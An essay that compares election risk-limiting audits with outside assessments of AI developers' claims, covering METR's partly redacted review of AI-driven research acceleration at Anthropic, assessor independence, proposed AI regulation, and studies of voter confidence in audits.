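In 2026, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work shows what deep access makes possible and what it means for people who don't have it.

Anthropic had published its own answer in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

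Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included training metrics, computing power by area, scores of unreleased models and the company's forecasts.

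METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing it give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

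Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't see "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because Anthropic used its right to remove any non-public information. The missing evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

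Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. In a separate review published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

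On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or any of the redacted material. White conceded that outsiders would struggle to check METR's work as a result, and called this a trade-off that the company is still weighing.

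### What a skeptic can conclude

METR published a more alarming conclusion than Anthropic's public statement in August, and it says it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. The redactions therefore didn't hide the main finding, which is some reassurance to anyone who suspects Anthropic of playing down the danger. They could still hide how bad the details are, particularly on bottlenecks, and nobody outside knows what the abandoned check of computing power would have found.

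Someone who suspects Anthropic of hype is worse off. The public evidence is an index that gives a speed-up of 1.1 or 2.9 depending on the analysis, and they cannot see the better evidence. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may well be true, but a skeptic cannot check it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another honest reader might have reached a different number.

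Counting hidden evidence against whoever makes a claim, as the rule for missing ballots does, gives a rough sense of what the public evidence supports. Public analyses put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, so under this rule nobody can confirm either that it is at least two or that it is below two. The evidence supports only the modest claim that progress has probably sped up.

Treating the redacted evidence like a missing ballot is too harsh, because nobody has read a missing ballot, and METR did read this evidence. How much weight its reading deserves depends on who METR is. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from the public version that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

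Anthropic could reduce the problem with little effort by publishing a cryptographic hash of the unredacted report, which would reveal none of its contents to rivals. In a few years, when the redacted information is no longer sensitive, the company could release the full report, and anyone could use the hash to confirm that it was the one METR wrote in 2026.

### Who picks the observers, and who pays

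In September 2026, before METR's assessment came out, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would require many METR staff to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

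METR contradicted Anthropic in November, which counts against the suspicion that friendship would keep it quiet. The concern that its authority can be revoked held up better. Anthropic canceled one check, and METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which have supplied access and free use of their models, so its ability to do its job depends on the companies it judges. One member of METR's Anthropic team had discussed a role at the company and received an offer. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

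Brundage and colleagues propose rules for such cases: assessors should disclose financial ties, wait before moving between jobs at a developer and an assessor, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient assessor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying assessors that make them less dependent on the companies they assess. These rules are sensible, but they aim for neutral experts. Election audits don't rely on finding neutral people; in Colorado, for example, each party nominates someone it trusts.

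An AI version might let critics on each side nominate a reader. The state attorneys general who think OpenAI hid dangers could name one, and people who think Anthropic exaggerates them could name another. Both readers would sign the same confidentiality agreement and read the same evidence, including what the public can't see, and each could publish a one-line verdict that the company could not edit. The company could reject a nominee for security reasons, such as working for a competitor, but not for their opinions, and an outside referee would rule on disputed rejections. If the two readers agreed, each side would hear the same verdict from a reader it chose.

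Paying readers is probably easier than finding suitable ones. METR's eleven weeks came to about half a person-year of work, a trivial expense for a company of Anthropic's size. Developers could pay into a common fund at a fixed rate, and the fund could pay every reader the same amount whatever they concluded. But readers have to understand how companies train these models, and many people with that knowledge have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or share an office with people who do.

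## What follows when the sample does not support the claim

If trusted readers on both sides agree that the evidence for a claim is too weak, someone has to decide what happens next. Election officials running a risk-limiting audit decide in advance that they will read more ballots and, if those aren't enough, all of them.

### From a larger sample to a full count

In the contest with a reported result of 55% to 45%, auditors stop when their score reaches 20. Suppose the score is 6 after 600 ballots. The auditors keep that score and draw more ballots, and if the announced shares are right, they will typically need about 240 more. If the machines had swapped the candidates' totals, the score after 600 ballots would typically be about 0.0001, and officials would save time by starting the full hand count at once.

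Even when a sample makes it almost certain that the announced winner lost, auditors can't use it to name a new one. Hall and colleagues explain that changing a result on statistical grounds alone is generally illegal, and that it is unwise because an unlucky sample could unseat a rightful winner. Auditors therefore need a full hand count to replace the reported outcome, though a sample can be enough to confirm it.

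The risk limit holds only if officials must do a full count whenever the sample does not support the reported result. Suppose the reported winner really lost and the risk limit is 5%. If the full count is mandatory, the wrong result stands at most 5% of the time. If officials may decline the count, and do so half the time, the wrong result can stand up to 52.5% of the time, which is 5% plus half of the other 95%.

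The count also has to finish before the result becomes final. Colorado requires this, according to Verified Voting, but Wisconsin's check of its 2024 results came four months too late.

### Finding errors without acting on them

An audit that counts a fixed share of precincts can miss an error that changed the winner. If a county has 200 precincts and a fault in three of them changed the winner, a 1% audit covers two precincts and has about a 3% chance of including a faulty one. Errors clustered like this in Humboldt County, California, where the voting system dropped a whole batch of 197 ballots and the routine hand check didn't catch it.

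The second failure is to find an error and leave the result alone. Older audits aimed only to find an error if the outcome was wrong, whereas a risk-limiting audit aims to do a full hand count in that case. Hall and colleagues call this shift crucial. Officials could make an older audit risk-limiting by hand-counting every ballot after a single error, but with hand-marked ballots they would do a full count nearly every time.

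The laws of Tennessee and West Virginia, as Hall and colleagues described them in 2009, show how much the wording matters. Both states hand counted a few precincts and treated a difference of more than 1% from the machine count as a warning.

| | Tennessee | West Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 3% of precincts | 5% of precincts |
| If the difference exceeds 1% | Count another 3% | Count every paper record |
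| If it still exceeds 1% | Officials may count more precincts, as they "consider appropriate" | Does not arise |

A Tennessee official who found large errors twice could lawfully stop there. West Virginia's law removed that choice and also required a full count if the sample pointed to a different winner. It still didn't limit risk, because its 1% trigger is too high for a close race. Machines that switched 0.4% of the votes would move the margin by 0.8 points, enough to reverse a contest decided by half a point, without reaching the trigger.

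Colorado's law has a subtler gap. It defines an incorrect outcome as one that a "full recount" would contradict, and Hall and colleagues warned in 2009 that officials might treat running the ballots through the machines again as a full recount. FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 1. Elections § 1-7-515. Risk-limiting audits* still has that wording in its January 2025 text. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) close the gap by requiring a minimum chance, set in advance, of a full hand count when that count would show a different outcome.

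### AI claims that have a full count

Some AI claims have an equivalent of the hand count. If a developer reports that a model answered 99% of 10,000 test questions acceptably, and a random sample doesn't support this, people can grade all 10,000 answers. At two minutes each, that would take about 330 hours. The resulting figure replaces the developer's, whether it is higher or lower.

A claim about 10 million logged conversations could in principle be checked by a full count, but at the same speed that would take roughly 170 person-years. Software could do the grading, but critics would then have to trust the software.

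When the evidence for "This model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon" falls short, testers have no equivalent of a full hand count to settle the question. One successful attempt refutes the claim, but failed attempts never prove it, because nobody can list every question a determined person might ask. Testers can sample from a list of known tricks, but the result covers only that list.

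### Choosing the consequence beforehand

For claims of this second kind, a developer could commit to a consequence before testing begins. It would take effect automatically if the evidence hadn't reached the agreed strength by an agreed date.

| Consequence | What it prevents | What it costs if the claim was true |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw or weaken the claim | People relying on poor evidence | Some good publicity |
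| Delay release | Harm to or by outside users | Revenue, and the benefits to users |
| Restrict use | Harm from the riskiest uses | A feature that some customers need |
| Hand the decision to an outside body | The developer judging its own case | Time, and perhaps a bad decision |

Delaying a model is a worse fallback than a hand count in one important respect. Either one wastes money if it is needless, but a hand count ends with the right answer, while a delay ends with nobody knowing whether the model was safe. Developers will therefore press for easy standards, so critics should examine the standard as closely as the result.

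The choice of consequence also depends on which way critics think the claim is wrong. Delaying a release protects people who fear that a developer has understated a danger. It doesn't help people who suspect hype, because holding back a product can make it look more powerful. A public withdrawal of the claim is more useful to them.

A developer can attach different consequences to progressively stronger claims. For example, it might promise to offer a model to vetted customers once testers have shown that fewer than one in 100 attacks from a fixed pool get past its filters, and to everyone once they have shown that fewer than one in 1,000 do. With a 5% risk limit, the first claim requires 299 randomly drawn attacks with no successes, and the second requires 2,995. If testers can establish neither claim, the model stays in the laboratory. As long as testers must establish the weaker claim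 before the stronger one, the chance of confirming any false claim is at most 5%, because they would first have to confirm the weakest false claim.

The timing of a check matters, as it does in an election. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, though harm may already have happened. Once a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall them, so any check has to finish before then.

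Brundage and colleagues propose something close to automatic withdrawal. They want assessors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change, as they might when a company alters the model or the software around it. This would stop a company from advertising an old assessment of a different system. They also suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could strip assessors of accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. That would put pressure on careless assessors, but it wouldn't give any assessor the power to hold back a model.

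### Who decides in 2026

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. As with a risk-limiting audit's escalation rule, the company writes down the trigger and the response beforehand. Unlike in an audit, the company also decides whether the trigger has been met, and can rewrite it.

AI companies can loosen their own safety commitments. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities, but the company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies have a reason for such clauses, because one that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. But an election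 audit is not risk-limiting if the state can loosen the risk limit after seeing a close result, so Colorado publishes its limit a month before the election.

Outside assessors can publish findings that a company dislikes, but they can't impose consequences. METR's November judgment that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold did not by itself require any response. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors usually get private information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, so outsiders may not know what an assessor agreed not to examine.

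A company's restraint can be real even when it is voluntary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and paused some model launches. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. No failed test forced these steps and Anthropic can end them when it chooses, so they resemble an extra hand count that an official orders out of caution.

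### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants some of these decisions taken out of companies' hands. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
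2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
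5. The law would moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

The second element would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", a power that present arrangements lack. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process. Amodei's reason for wanting a law, quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, is that a single company's defection is enough to endanger the public.

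This would make outside testing binding, but it seems to leave the burden of proof where the older election audits left it. A government that has to show an unacceptable risk will let a model through when its testers find nothing, which may happen because they had only two weeks and asked the wrong questions. A rule modeled on the risk-limiting audit would hold the model back until the developer's evidence was strong enough. OpenAI's leaders came closer to this on the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with laboratories proving their safeguards before crossing each one. That puts the burden on developers, but a shared agreement among laboratories would need someone to enforce it.

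The waiting period applies to every much stronger model, so nobody has to win an argument before it takes effect. But it ends after 60 days whether or not evaluators find problems, much as a 1% audit stops after 1% of precincts whatever the results. Letting an agency extend the wait would help only if the law specified what evidence ends it.

### Objections to the plan

David Sacks based his charge of "regulatory capture" on the plan's fixed costs, which large laboratories can afford and small firms can't. He had in mind the many small custom models that businesses now use. Amodei's rules are for frontier models, so a sensible legal definition would exempt most of the small ones. The objection is stronger for a new company that wants to train a frontier model. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter, and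 covering them would make Sacks's complaint much stronger.

David Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) criticized an earlier version of the plan in Amodei's September essay, which compared METR's work at Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf wrote that bank regulators matter because serious government penalties back them up, and METR has no such backing. The blocking power proposed in the November essay would largely answer this objection if Congress enacts it.

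Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the blocking power but expects disputes over judgment calls because risk assessment is so immature. The group estimates with its model that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. These are uncertain estimates from one model, but they are a good reason not to judge a delay by its calendar length.

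In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the premise that careful work can make the risks very small, but agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Senate negotiators' September draft would instead override state AI laws, though it would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

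None of this was law by early December. The laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to regulate AI, though Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on improving their models than block models that cross an ability threshold. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, that an independent body verify the figures, and that research on new capabilities be capped, for example at 15%. Larsen and Dean estimate that starting in January 2027 would gain about a year. Whatever the right cap, a company's claim about how it uses its computing power is much easier to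 check than a claim of safety, because the company has a finite number of chips and can log what each one does. If a sample of those logs didn't support the company's figures, someone could go through all of them. METR had planned a narrower check at Anthropic, on how it splits computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped it.

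## Whether audits persuade the losing side

An audit can correct a wrong result, but it may not persuade the losing side to accept a correct one. Bernhard and colleagues want an election's losers to have no valid grounds for a challenge, and a careful audit of trustworthy ballots can come close to that. Political scientists have studied whether the losers then believe the result, mostly by surveying voters about real and imaginary elections. So far they have found that audits raise voters' confidence a little and that who won matters much more.

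### Confidence follows the winner

*Contingent Confidence* (Clinton, 2025) reports surveys of about 54,000 voters between mid-October and mid-December 2024. The main question was how likely it was that officials had counted the nation's votes accurately. Before the presidential election, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about a quarter of Republicans expressed confidence in the count. When the television networks projected that Donald Trump had won, Republican confidence immediately rose by 31 percentage points and Democratic confidence fell by 12. By mid-December the parties were equally confident, and almost 40% of each party's supporters still doubted the count.

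No state had audited its results by election night, and the way votes were counted had not changed since the day before, yet the most polarized people changed their minds the most. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters judge a count by its procedures.

Party leaders' statements probably matter too. Republicans had campaigned on slogans such as "Too Big to Rig", which implied that fraud was coming, while Democrats said before and after the vote that the process was sound, and Kamala Harris conceded promptly. Twice as many Democrats expressed confidence after losing in 2024 as Republicans had after losing in 2020. Clinton can't separate the effect of losing from that of leaders' statements, since voters experienced both together. But local Democratic officeholders and officials, who were closer to the party's message and knew more about elections, lost no confidence.

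Good election administration may narrow the gap in confidence between voters whose candidate won and those whose candidate lost. *County Election Administration Promotes Voter Confidence in US Elections for Election Losers* (Ritter, 2026) matched more than 50,000 survey responses from 2012 to 2022 with an index of how well each county runs its elections. In the worst-run counties, 73% of voters whose presidential candidate won were very confident that officials had counted their own vote correctly, compared with 61% of those whose candidate lost. In the best-run counties, the figures were 70% and 73% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

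Little of the credit can go to audits, because only two of the index's 19 parts concern them, and both record whether the state has an audit law, not whether anyone carried out a good audit. The other parts include waiting times, rejected mail ballots and online registration. Counties that run elections well may also differ from the rest in ways that Ritter's controls for income and racial diversity miss.

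The gap also closed partly because winners were less confident in better-run counties. Losers' confidence that their state's votes were counted accurately rose from 43% in the worst-run counties to about 47% in the best-run, while winners' confidence fell from 56% to about 47%. Ritter suggests that winners dislike rules that make voting easier for their opponents. The analysis counts people as winners if their party carried their state, because using the national winner gave results that contradicted earlier research. Choosing a definition for that reason makes the finding less secure.

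### Reading about an audit

Experiments can better isolate the effect of an audit because researchers can randomly choose who hears about one. For *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence* (2023), Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues had YouGov survey 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that officials had conducted audits and that none changed the outcome. The other two groups read all of this and also that one state's audit had found a difference in the total vote count, given as 0.02% to one group and 1% to the other.

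Merely mentioning an audit had no measurable effect on people's confidence that the right candidate had won. The increase was 0.005 on the researchers' scale, far less than the margin of error. Stating the difference the audit found raised confidence by 0.060 when the difference was 0.02% and by 0.055 when it was 1%. Neither version clearly changed people's views on whether the election was secure or whether officials had counted votes as voters intended.

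One explanation for why news of an error makes people more confident is that they had expected worse. Most Republicans in the survey thought that officials miscount more than 5% of ballots, and only 13% thought the figure was below 1%. To someone who expects an error above 5%, a 1% difference is good news. A specific number may also be easier to believe than a general assurance, because reporting it means admitting that something went wrong.

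Audits seem to leave most of the partisan gap in confidence in place, though the subgroup figures are rough. Among people who read nothing about an audit, Democrats were about 0.45 more confident than Republicans that the right candidate had won. Reading about the 0.02% difference raised confidence by about 0.10 among Republicans, the losing side in this scenario. Democrats' confidence rose slightly too, so the gap shrank by about a sixth. Reading about the 1% difference raised Republicans' confidence by only about 0.03.

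In a second experiment, each person compared pairs of counties and chose the one whose results they trusted more. The descriptions of the counties varied at random in six ways.

| What varied | Effect on trust in the county's result |
|---|---|
| How officials released the audit's findings | Posting them publicly helped more than anything else; keeping them private hurt more than anything else |
| Share of votes audited | 1% hurt, 5% made no difference, 10% helped |
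| Who conducted the audit | An outside contractor helped; state and local officials made no difference |
| Ballots that differed (0, 10 or 100) | No consistent effect |
| Winner's party | People trusted results more when their own side had won |
| Office (president or school board) | Very little |

Republicans and independents strongly preferred contractors, while Democrats trusted them less than officials. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this split to two partisan reviews of the 2020 election, in Arizona and Wisconsin, that Republican legislators commissioned from outsiders. Otherwise, Democrats and Republicans reacted to audits in much the same way.

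Public posting did much better than everything else, which is encouraging for methods such as SOBA that let observers check the records themselves. But the experiment tested only whether people like hearing that findings are public, and hardly any voters would download the files.

### Showing people the process

Election offices usually describe an audit in a press release or a long spreadsheet. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports a test of one-page graphics as an alternative. More than 6,000 Americans each saw either a graphic about a real audit in an example jurisdiction or, for comparison, one about recycling. The audit graphics explained the audit's steps, its results, or both.

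All three audit graphics raised confidence in the example jurisdiction's elections. The one that broke the process into simple steps raised it most, and the one that gave only results raised it least. Independents responded more than Democrats or Republicans.

People who had seen the audit were no more confident than before about elections beyond the example jurisdiction, whether in their own town, their state or the country. If people treat AI companies the same way, a sound audit of one model's test score will do little to raise confidence in the developer's other claims, let alone its rivals'.

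The survey ran from October 25 to November 4, 2024, the day before the election, so no participant was on the losing side yet. An explanation that reassures people before an election may not reassure them after their side loses. Clinton's daily interviews show how quickly views moved on election night.

In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed Florida voters after an election. They recruited 1,088 people through YouGov and 1,351 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and combined the two groups. Some read the audit report from their own county. Others explored a public, interactive dashboard from Leon County that shows images of the ballots beside the audit's findings. The rest answered the questions about confidence without seeing either.

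The researchers conclude that seeing an audit can make voters more confident, that the format matters, and that interactive displays are promising. They plan to repeat the work in other states. They showed the audit to people who would never have looked for it, so publishing a dashboard would have less effect. A person who suspects fraud and opens the ballot images may also be looking for something to object to.

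### The sample that looks too small

None of these experiments dealt with how few ballots a risk-limiting audit can need, which is the feature that surprises people most. Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) addressed it in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*. They give the example of Denver, where auditors checked 523 of 393,826 ballots after the 2020 election. They also calculated that 166 of 15.6 million ballots could have been enough to audit Kenya's presidential election of October 2017.

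In March 2021, researchers recruited 105 Americans through Prolific and described an election with about three million voters and a lead of up to 20 points. They explained in general terms that officials would check a sample of ballots by hand, and 74 people said this would, or might, strengthen their confidence. When asked the minimum number of ballots officials should check, people gave a median answer of 6.9% of the total, or about 200,000 ballots. Twelve of the 83 people who gave a usable number wanted officials to count every ballot. The number actually required ranged from 51 to 2,372, depending on the margin.

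Finally, participants learned the real number and answered the question about confidence again.

| | People in group | Positive before seeing the number | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50 | 33 | 25 |
| Republicans | 23 | 20 | 9 |
| Independents | 21 | 14 | 8 |
| Everyone, including those who gave no party | 105 | 74 | 46 |

A third of the participants went from a positive view of the audit to a negative one. Nearly everyone who ended with a negative view said the sample was too small, and a few took its size as a sign that officials weren't making a serious effort. Republicans started with the most positive view of the audit and lost the most enthusiasm, but there were only 23 of them, so the difference between the parties could be chance.

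The study probably exaggerates the drop, because participants saw a figure like 300 just after writing down their own, which was often in the hundreds of thousands. The participants were also few, young and well educated. They read that auditors would be "99% certain" of the outcome, which is the common misreading of a risk limit. Those who doubted the 99% were right to, but not for the reason they gave. Still, Jaffe and colleagues found a preference for larger samples in a much bigger survey, so the basic finding looks sound.

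Officials can't win over people who distrust small samples by choosing a stricter risk limit. If the winner leads by 12 points, a ballot-comparison audit that finds no errors can stop after 49 ballots at a 5% limit, and after 224 at a limit of one in a million. Someone who thinks 49 ballots out of ten million is absurdly few won't be reassured by 224. An AI developer should expect the same reaction if its reviewers read 299 conversations out of ten million to show that fewer than 1% are harmful.

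Dalela and colleagues suggest that officials could check more ballots than the mathematics requires, which adds fairly little work where most of the effort goes into the manifest. But once the evidence is strong, extra ballots from the same statewide contest add almost nothing to it, and counting them for show encourages the belief that bigger audits are better.

Dalela and colleagues also propose splitting one large audit into many local ones, which seems a better use of the effort. If each of Texas's 254 counties read 100 randomly drawn ballots at two minutes a ballot, the work would take each county a little over three hours. Each county would have about a 95% chance of noticing a fault that misread 3% of its ballots, even if the fault was too small to affect the statewide winner. The confidence that people gained from one jurisdiction's audit didn't carry over to their own, so evidence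 about the place where they voted may matter more to them than a statewide number.

None of these studies tested an explanation of why a small random sample is enough. The success of the step-by-step graphic suggests that one might help.

### Georgia, 2020

In its first statewide audit, Georgia hand counted every ballot in the presidential race rather than a sample. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of a percentage point, so close that a batch audit would have needed well over a million ballots. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, a Republican who had supported Trump, ordered the full count, and counties finished the roughly five million ballots in about a week.

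The hand count put Biden ahead by 12,284 votes, close to the machines' figure. During the count, officials also found several thousand ballots in four counties that were missing from the original totals. Adding them cut Biden's lead, since more of them were for Trump than for Biden. Losing candidates should want an audit to find and correct errors that hurt them. But the discovery also gave Trump's supporters evidence that the first count had been careless.

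Trump requested a machine recount, as Georgia law allowed, and it put Biden's lead at 11,779 votes. On January 2, 2021, Trump told Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger by phone that he wanted to "find 11,780 votes". By then election workers had counted the ballots three times, with Republican officials overseeing each count. A larger audit sample could not have given Trump more evidence, because the audit had already included every ballot.

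The hand count may still have persuaded some Georgia Republicans to accept the result, but we can't observe how they would have reacted without it. Nationally, Republican confidence in the count collapsed after 2020 and had not recovered by October 2024. Jaffe and colleagues note that more than half of Republican candidates in the 2022 midterms had cast doubt on the 2020 result.

### Arizona, 2021

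If losing voters distrust the officials who ran the election, one remedy is to let their side pick the auditor. Arizona's Republican-controlled Senate did this in 2021, when it hired Cyber Ninjas, a small Florida security company with no experience auditing elections, to review the 2.1 million ballots cast in Maricopa County in 2020. The company's chief executive had spread claims that Trump lost because of fraud.

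The company's hand count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer, so Biden's lead grew by 360. A finding against the interests of the people who paid for it should carry extra weight. But the same report raised questions about tens of thousands of ballots for other reasons, such as that a voter seemed to have moved. County officials said the reviewers had misunderstood ordinary records. Trump told supporters that the review had uncovered fraud.

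Unlike officials running a risk-limiting audit, the reviewers had not decided beforehand what evidence would settle the matter. When the count confirmed the winner, they moved on to other suspicions.

The review probably also damaged the idea of outside auditors. Democrats attacked it as partisan from the start, and two years later they were the group that trusted contractors less. A reviewer picked by one side may convince neither, because the winners suspect bias and the losers can ignore an unwelcome finding. This is a reason to let critics on both sides of an AI claim nominate reviewers who see the same evidence, and to agree on the question before any reviewer starts.

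### Texas, 2026

Texas began its first mandatory risk-limiting audit on November 18, 2026. A Republican legislature had passed the first law requiring one in 2021, and Verified Voting notes that the requirement adds to an older one to hand count some precincts. The audit included the US Senate race, in which the Democrat, James Talarico, had beaten the Republican, Ken Paxton, by nearly 1.2 million votes, according to the public radio station KWBU (2026). With that 12-point lead, an error-free comparison audit at a 5% risk limit would need 49 ballots, and a polling audit about 420.

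Paxton had already conceded, so the audit did not have to convince the losing candidate. In a short speech that Birenbaum (2026) quotes, he congratulated Talarico and promised to pray that the winner would do good for Texas.

Some activists rejected the Texas audit before it was finished. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called it "worse than useless", and the podcaster Joe Oltmann, who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wrote that "A dice roll is not an audit", according to Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. Counties were still reading ballots when the article appeared on November 20, and Texas law requires the secretary of state to publish the findings within days of the audit's end.

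Logan and Oltmann both wanted a hand count of every ballot instead, though there is no statistical justification for one when the lead is 12 points. Logan also wanted investigators to compare voter lists with other databases to check that voters were citizens living at their stated addresses. A full hand count would not address that, because a ballot doesn't show whether the person who cast it was eligible. Oltmann also wanted officials to publish every chain-of-custody record, a reasonable request that resembles the compliance audit Jamroga and colleagues recommend before anyone samples a ballot.

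Tarrant County, Texas, had already done a full hand count that year. In January, Taylor Rehmet, a Democrat, won a runoff for a state Senate seat around Fort Worth. The partial audit that state law requires found no errors. The Secretary of State's office then let the county extend the audit to every polling place and mail ballot precinct, and all the hand counts matched the machine counts, Tarrant County (2026) announced on February 19. Allison Campolo, who chairs the county's Democrats, told KERA News (2026) that the count had shown the voting system to be sound but that it wasn't clear why it had been necessary. She said the audit could only "cast doubt or give you peace of mind".

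Campolo's remark points to a drawback of extra auditing. When officials audit more than usual after a surprising result, the winning side may take it as an accusation, and the losing side may take it as a sign that something was wrong. Officials avoid this if the law sets the size of the audit in advance, regardless of who wins.

### Doubts about a result that Republicans liked

Distrust of elections extends beyond Republicans. The Election Truth Alliance, a group that questions the 2024 result, published a long criticism of that year's audits on November 2, 2026, the day before the midterms. In *Auditing the Audits* (Griffiths 2026), a former company auditor compares those audits with the rules for publicly traded companies. Independent auditors, who are inspected by a regulator, examine a company's accounts, and a failure leads to deeper testing. In most places, the officials who run an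 election also certify that it was sound, and they rarely widen their checks or invite outsiders when they find a discrepancy.

That criticism is stronger than the complaint about dice because it concerns who does the checking and what happens after an error, rather than the number of ballots. Greenhalgh and Jefferson reached similar conclusions about the swing states without disputing who won. The escalation rule in a risk-limiting audit requires officials to do what Griffiths accuses them of avoiding.

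The comparison with companies has limits. Griffiths concedes that Enron and Wirecard collapsed despite having licensed auditors. A company's accounts contain thousands of judgments that an outsider can't easily repeat, so investors have to rely on the auditor's independence. In a good election audit, observers from each party can watch someone read the ballots, and if that works, it matters less who employs that person.

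Weak audits make the losing side harder to persuade. If a state calls a check "risk-limiting" when the check couldn't have changed the result, a critic who finds this out has a valid complaint and can use it to support a much less plausible claim about who won.

### Candidates, courts, experts and voters

People who ask whether audits convince losers often mean several different audiences, and these want different things.

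A losing candidate mostly needs to know whether it is worth continuing to contest the result. Paxton, who trailed by 12 points, gave up before the audit began, as nearly all candidates do after a clear defeat. An audit is more likely to matter to a candidate who trails by a point or two, suspects a fault and does not want to look like a sore loser. It offers little to one who has decided to reject the result whatever the audit finds. Candidates are still the most valuable people to persuade, because their supporters listen to them. If Democrats stayed more confident in 2024 than Republicans had in 2020 partly because their candidate conceded, an audit that helps a candidate concede may raise public trust more than one that voters read about.

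Courts ask whether someone broke the law, whether the violation affected the result and whether the person suing has the right to sue, so a judge may never reach an audit's statistics. In November 2020 the lawyer Lin Wood asked a federal court to stop Georgia from certifying Biden's win, complaining among other things that Republican monitors had not been able to watch the hand count properly. Judge Steven Grimberg, a Trump appointee, refused, partly because Wood had no standing. When a judge does consider the statistics, a record of every ballot drawn and how people read it is useful evidence, as long as state law says what the audit can change.

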